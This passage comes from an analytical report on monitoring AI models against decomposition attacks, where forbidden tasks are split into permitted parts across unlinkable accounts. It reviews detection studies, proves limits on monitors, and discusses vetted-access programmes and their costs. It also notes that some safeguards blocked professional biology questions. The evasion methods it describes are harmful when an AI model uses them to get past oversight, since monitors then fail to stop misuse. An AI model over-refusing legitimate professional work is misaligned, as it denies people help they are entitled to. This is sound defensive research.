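TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful goals that were absent from its training, meaning that it blocked at least one part of each. It wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A sequential monitor in the same test wrongly blocked more than 10%, which is unsurprising because it was designed to follow one user. TwinGate's first block came on average at request 2.65, so users typically already had one or two answers, and the test didn't measure how much they could have done with the parts that got through. Requiring three matching earlier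 requests instead of one would make the system more cautious about blocking, but it reduced detection from 77% to 51%.

Memory is a practical limit. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory can hold about 6 million requests, and the system can process 1,700 requests a second, which would fill the memory in about an hour. Merging similar requests cuts storage to a quarter while preserving most of the detection ability, and larger databases exist. The provider still has to decide how long it may keep users' requests.

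Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, use a step that needs little computation to decide when to run one that needs more. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score. The system then adds the request to the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. A language model examines the most suspicious requests in a cluster together if the new request scores fairly high on its own, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold. If the threshold were 2, for example, three requests that score 0.7 each would trigger this review, although none would alone. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

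Brown and colleagues tested this on cybersecurity tasks spread over several accounts and hidden in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system detected 65.8% of the campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor detected 55% at the same rate of false refusals. To detect 85%, the new system had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the ordinary monitor in 9.01%. Both did better when the ratio was ten to one, but they report that the new system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large provider's traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

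Both systems depend on recognising that two requests serve the same goal, and ordinary embeddings are poor at this. In an example from Liao and colleagues, someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions serve one goal, but their texts have little in common. The researchers trained a small encoder on pairs of questions that share a goal. For each new question, the encoder retrieves the most closely related earlier ones from any session, and a language model then judges the new and earlier questions together.

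When the researchers reworded the questions, the top ten results included 65% of the other parts of the same goal, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose encoder, which is more than 25 times as large. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the share of harmful questions flagged rose from 49.5% with one retrieved question to 76.5% with five, and 91% of the flags with five were right. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones, far more than a provider could refuse automatically. Liao and colleagues therefore offer the method for monitoring and triage. They also note that it requires a provider to keep and search sensitive histories.

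In a further test, the encoder searched among 50,000 real questions from chatbot users, and its top result belonged to the right goal 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added, for each question, five similar ones that served other goals. A few legitimate questions on the same subject therefore reduced accuracy much more than a large volume of unrelated traffic.

### Two worlds that look the same

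A monitor that recognised every part of every forbidden goal would still face a problem, because legitimate users ask for the same parts. Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, examines this problem with other colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026). They distinguish the requests that a service can connect from the answers that someone actually combines.

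A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect with each other, for example through an account, their timing or their route through the network. An access coalition is a person or group that can bring all of its answers together. A person with three unconnected accounts is one access coalition, but their requests form three linkable groups. If family members share an account but never compare answers, their requests form one linkable group even though the family contains several access coalitions.

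Suppose questions about cats, size and stripes come from three separate accounts. In one case, the same person owns all three accounts and combines the answers into the concept of a tiger. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. The questions, accounts, order and times are identical in both cases.

Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can use the requests to tell these worlds apart. In the proof, any random choices the monitor makes use the same random numbers in both worlds. Its first decision then depends only on the first request, so it is the same in both. Each later decision depends only on the requests so far and the earlier decisions, so it is also the same. If the monitor allows all three answers, somebody in the first world has the concept of a tiger, though nobody in the second does. If it blocks one, it stops the attack in the first world but also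 refuses an innocent person in the second.

A better language model doesn't help, because its summaries, embeddings, suspicion scores and drafted answers come from the same requests and are therefore the same in both worlds. The service would need evidence from outside the requests about who combines the answers.

The proof shows that such pairs of worlds exist, but not that real attackers usually look like unconnected strangers. For instance, three accounts with one owner might become active at suspiciously similar times. The theory allows the monitor to use every such clue, so the monitor's success in practice depends on how much the clues reveal.

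### When legitimate users are recognisable

If the clues reveal nothing, and the attacker has one try at each part, Sun and colleagues can calculate the best result that any monitor could achieve:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is the expected number of legitimate requests that the monitor blocks. D is the smallest number of legitimate requests it could block and still stop every forbidden task. Suppose that each week 40 legitimate users ask about cats, 100 about size and 10 about stripes. Blocking every question about stripes stops users from rebuilding the concept of a tiger and blocks the fewest legitimate requests, so D is 10. A monitor that does this in half of the weeks, chosen at random, blocks an average of five legitimate requests a week, so B is 5, and half of the attacks succeed.

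In the researchers' dataset, D is 1,998 of the 11,393 legitimate requests, or 17.54%. If a provider is willing to refuse only 1% of all legitimate requests, B is about 114, and even an ideal monitor lets about 94% of attacks succeed.

The monitor can refuse far fewer legitimate requests if legitimate users come in recognisable, lasting groups. For example, if all ten questions about stripes come from a school that asks them every year, the monitor can answer the school and block newcomers. With such groups, the monitor had to refuse about 0.80% of matching legitimate requests to stop every attack, down from 17.54%. The legitimate users it still refuses are new ones, such as a student using the service for the first time.

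Real traffic presumably lies between these extremes. When the researchers assigned legitimate users to groups at random, a rule that blocked newcomers and refused 1% of matching requests still let a median of 80% of attacks succeed.

The favourable case also requires that attackers get only one try. With the 1% limit and lasting groups, attack success rises from zero to 37% if everyone may try twice, and to 92% with sixteen tries. Legitimate newcomers try again too, and every further refusal counts towards the limit, so the monitor has to apply its rule less often. This part of the problem disappears if the provider counts only the legitimate users who never get an answer, because the formula then no longer depends on the number of tries. But repeated tries also show an attacker which requests pass, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether a block was right.

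### Ten policies and two caps

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when asked for them outright. The tasks consist of 365 operations, small pieces of functionality each with its own automatic tests. The researchers also used 11,393 legitimate requests for the same operations, and checked that an answer to each one passes the same tests. Another 1.5 million ordinary requests served as unrelated traffic.

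A policy had to stay within two caps: it could refuse at most 1% of the matching legitimate requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers set each policy's threshold on separate tasks. They then evaluated it on 21 tasks from 20 families of related tasks, with one try at each operation:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching legitimate requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
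|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in single requests | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Safety classifier on single requests | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters with a language model as judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cumulative summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Comparison with known forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Extracted facts, judged separately | 100% | 0% | 0% |
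| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact list of operations, all users combined | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

No policy stopped the attacks while staying within the caps. This was also true on 11 task families that were new to the defences, where every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

The policy in the last row of the table had exact information about which operation each request would supply, which no real provider has. It stopped every attack, but it also refused more than a fifth of the matching legitimate requests, because requests from unrelated users kept adding up to tasks that none of them was attempting. When the researchers made it keep a separate tally for each linkable group, it refused no requests and so stopped no attacks. The monitors lacked information about who would combine the answers. A reference program given that information as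 well stopped every attack with no false refusals.

The rows for realistic monitors are weaker evidence. Four of these policies used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which received at most 400 characters of each request. The legitimate requests all began with the same introduction, so the cutoff usually removed the part that stated what the user wanted. A stronger judge given the full text might do better, up to the theoretical limits.

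The experiment is also consistent with TwinGate's earlier success. Most harmless requests in TwinGate's test had little to do with the harmful goals, whereas this experiment included at least ten legitimate requests for each forbidden operation. Which test is more realistic depends on how often ordinary users need the same parts as attackers, and nobody has measured that in real traffic.

### What the caps add up to

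The two caps apply to different people, so a provider also needs the total. If s is the share of legitimate requests that touch a monitored operation, m the share of those that the policy refuses, and u the share of all other legitimate requests that it refuses, then

total false refusals = s × m + (1 − s) × u

If 10% of legitimate requests involve a monitored operation and the policy refuses as many as both caps allow, it would refuse 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.55% of legitimate requests. Out of a million, it would refuse 5,500, and 4,500 of those would not involve a monitored operation. The caps are not especially strict, since 0.55% is 11 times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's probe and classifier flagged.

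The formula can also make a harsh policy look mild. The exact list refused 22.34% of matching requests and no others, which is 2.2% of all legitimate requests if s is 10%, but only 0.22% if s is 1%. A provider that looked only at the total might accept 0.22%, even though people who need those operations for their work would still have more than one in five of those requests refused.

### How many misusers fit the assumptions

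Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can plan the split without the guarded model's help, open new accounts that the service can't connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. Every part has to be permitted, and enough legitimate users have to want the same parts. The service has only the record of requests and any information that connects them. It has no independent proof of identity and no information about how people use the answers.

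The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, which used small, innocent-looking tasks, met some of these conditions. But Brown and colleagues recount that Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The sessions could therefore be linked, although Anthropic linked them only after the group had broken into several organisations. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, which suggests that many misusers leave traces a provider can find.

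However, these are the people who got caught. An attacker who met every assumption would be unlikely to appear in such a report, so the known cases can't show how common such attackers are. Liao and colleagues note that estimating this would require providers' private logs. Even those logs would settle only part of the question, because they don't record who combines answers outside the service.

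The assumptions probably fit skilled groups better than novices. Novices often don't know in advance which parts they need, so they are more likely to ask for them in one long conversation, where a monitor such as TurnGate has the whole history. A well-funded group can plan how to split its requests and pay for new accounts, but if it uses the model to save time and labour, it has to send many requests, which leaves more traces to connect.

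Providers can partly control how easily people get new accounts. If every new account requires a payment or an identity check, an attacker who needs a new account for each part must pay or pass the check every time, while most legitimate users do so only once.

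## Controlling who may ask and what the answers can be used for

A record of requests can't show who combines the answers. A provider that wants to stop people from assembling a concept across accounts therefore needs information from outside that record, or control over what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues name several possible sources of information, including payment, reputation, credentials and reliable links between accounts. The controls they name include limits on the tools a model may use, permission that covers only a stated job, and closed environments for running programs. They don't test these measures, and they warn that the measures make access harder.

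### Verified identity

Identity checks let a monitor link accounts that belong to the same person and judge their questions about cats, size and stripes together. They therefore mainly hinder someone who works alone through several accounts. They do little against three verified people who each ask one question and share the answers, and they don't reveal what anyone wants the answers for.

Identity checks can also help a monitor recognise legitimate users. This may matter more, since Sun and colleagues found that false refusals fall greatly when legitimate users belong to recognisable groups. Suppose ten legitimate users ask about stripes each week, and nine of them are registered zoologists. A monitor that answers only registered zoologists stops an unregistered attacker and wrongly refuses one person a week instead of ten. However, the tenth person, perhaps a child with homework about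 zebras, never gets an answer.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals, asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Privacy-preserving credentials could in principle let users prove that they have only one account without giving their names. This would let a provider link a person's requests, but not verify the person's occupation.

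### A cost for each new account

New accounts help attackers partly because they allow more tries. In a setting chosen to favour the defence, Sun and colleagues found that two monitors let 9% and 0% of attacks succeed when attackers had one try at each part, but about 99% when they had two tries. Limiting the number of tries can therefore matter as much as improving the monitor.

If an attacker needs n parts, opens a new account for every try at a price of c, and gets each part with probability p per try, then

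expected cost = n × c / p

With three parts, a price of $20 and a one-in-four chance per try, the attacker pays $240 on average, while an ordinary user pays $20 once. That might put off a curious individual, but not a well-funded group. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes people using thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Partly in response, Anthropic has barred new programming accounts since September 2026 from editing earlier parts of a conversation in a way that helps distillers, though existing accounts still can for now.

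A fee is also hardest on people with little money. A waiting period is the same for rich and poor, but it delays legitimate newcomers with urgent problems. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a short waiting period of seven days before rejected applicants can reapply.

### Access for vetted professionals

The programmes that AI companies actually run go further than identity and ask about a person's work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general models block most cybersecurity work because the skills that find and fix a flaw can also exploit it. Professionals can apply for one of three levels of access:

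| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

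Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof of standing must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized Access application together. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses remain forbidden at every level, and approval does not remove the biology safeguards.

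OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and in April the company added levels for people who could prove they work in cybersecurity defence. Individuals and organisations can both apply. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, an application form for business customers in Japan, OpenAI describes the checks as a way to reduce the risk of misuse, not eliminate it.

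The rules for biology are tighter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. They must have a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for misuse by insiders, and they must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled only its first participants by September 2026. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models because the stronger Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development.

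These programmes give vetted users access to what the ordinary model refuses, so someone who needs only permitted parts has no reason to apply. They hinder assembly only if the provider also restricts some of the parts to vetted users. In the toy world, the provider would stop answering the public's questions about stripes but keep answering zoologists' questions. Anthropic has in effect done this in cybersecurity, where its general models withhold many skills that have ordinary defensive uses. Vetted access makes this restriction easier to accept, because the professionals who most need those skills can still get them.

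It also creates a new risk, since an approved user who turns to misuse gets fuller answers than before and doesn't have to split the request into parts. Caps on the number of users, background checks and the 24-hour rule are responses to this risk. The published rules show who is admitted and on what terms, but not how much misuse the programmes prevent.

### Separate models for separate users

A company can give vetted users a different model, or the same model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic offers one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has weaker safeguards and is only for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable ran with its normal safeguards, which send some cybersecurity tasks to a weaker model, so the gap of about five points is a rough measure of how much the safeguards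 lower Fable's score on that test.

OpenAI has built more specialised models. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as refusing less and having extra abilities for analysing software without its source code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery, which eligible organisations can use through a trusted-access programme.

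If the two versions differ only in their safeguards, the public model still has all the knowledge, and anyone who gets past its filters can use it. If the public model lacks the skill itself, it gives worse answers about the parts and is less able to combine them on its own. A developer could get both versions from one training run by confining the skill to a removable module, as Roland and colleagues did in their experiments. But as with any removal, users who already have the missing knowledge can put it in the prompt. Ordinary users also lose any legitimate help that depended on the skill.

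### Checks where knowledge becomes action

The main advantage of checking at the point of action is that it works the same way wherever a user put the concept together. Someone who has rebuilt the concept of a tiger still has to pass a keeper to enter the tiger enclosure, and the keeper doesn't need to know whether they learned about tigers from one account, ten accounts or a library.

For dangerous subjects, the keeper might be a supplier that sells specialised materials only to customers with a plausible need, or the owner of a computer system who decides who may test it. Anthropic's programme relies on such owners by requiring in-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic also restricts what approved firms may pass on. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval, and in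 a "managed service" the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The clients never question the model themselves, so they can't collect its answers and combine them.

When an AI agent runs a program in an environment the provider controls, the provider can also examine what the whole program does, even if its pieces came from separate conversations. Sun and colleagues count trusted evidence from tools and running programs as new information, which rereading the same requests does not provide. The provider cannot make this check if the user runs the pieces elsewhere.

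Approvals take time, and most of the people they delay have done nothing wrong. The approach is better suited to work that needs materials, equipment or someone's permission than to purely computational work, where a person with a finished program may need only a computer.

### People without an institution

Rules like these favour applicants who belong to established organisations in rich countries. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and individuals can apply only for the lowest level. Under an earlier version of its rules, the *Cyber Verification Program* of October 2026, Anthropic could refuse applicants for reasons that have little to do with their conduct, such as the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to share access. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's academic offer for GPT-Rosalind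 is for laboratories at US universities, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

Even a qualified applicant can be turned down for no clear reason. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes seeking access for personal research, passing the identity check and still being refused. Anthropic had accepted the same person at once. The researcher suspected a software fault, but the support staff couldn't pass the case on to anyone else. Cases like this are why applicants need a way to appeal, though one complaint isn't enough to tell how common they are.

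The companies have partial replies. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, with a decision due in two days, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. GPT-Rosalind opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The general models have also become less restrictive. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but not develop ways to exploit them. It expects its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt each session in its programming tool about 60% less often.

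These replies are stronger for security researchers than for biologists. A biologist without an institution can't join OpenAI's biology programme, however good the project. Approval rates by country and type of applicant would help outsiders judge how much talent the rules exclude, but Anthropic's rules give only target times.

### The privacy of everyone else

Vetted users submit documents and also give up privacy. Anthropic requires data retention by default so it can look for misuse, and OpenAI may restrict some capabilities for customers whose data it doesn't keep, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

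One reply is that only people who want sensitive abilities have to accept identity checks. Someone who asks what cats eat doesn't have to prove who they are. That is a good defence of the existing programmes, but they are limited because the provider still can't link the people who ask for permitted parts through anonymous accounts. Closing that gap would mean checking the identity of everyone who asks about permitted topics, and keeping records of what they asked, to catch the very few who are assembling something forbidden.

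Another response is to let customers hold the records themselves. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store their data in cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Anthropic developed the arrangement with more than 100 customers and says it is as private as keeping no data. It is a promising compromise for a bank or a hospital, but it does not help individuals on personal plans. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to recognise a pattern that spans several customers.

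### Models that need no account

Account rules don't apply to open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, Anthropic expected in June 2026 that abilities like those of its restricted Mythos model could become more common within six to twelve months.

The best reply is that even a short head start can be worth having. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that maintain critical software before it offered such abilities more widely. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks. Once a program's owner has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a downloadable model that finds the same flaw a year later is much less dangerous.

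OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly argues for giving vetted partners advanced models first, so that they can build defences against biological threats. But defences such as vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates. Once comparable models are free to download, account checks no longer apply to the people who use them, though checks on materials, equipment and permission still do.
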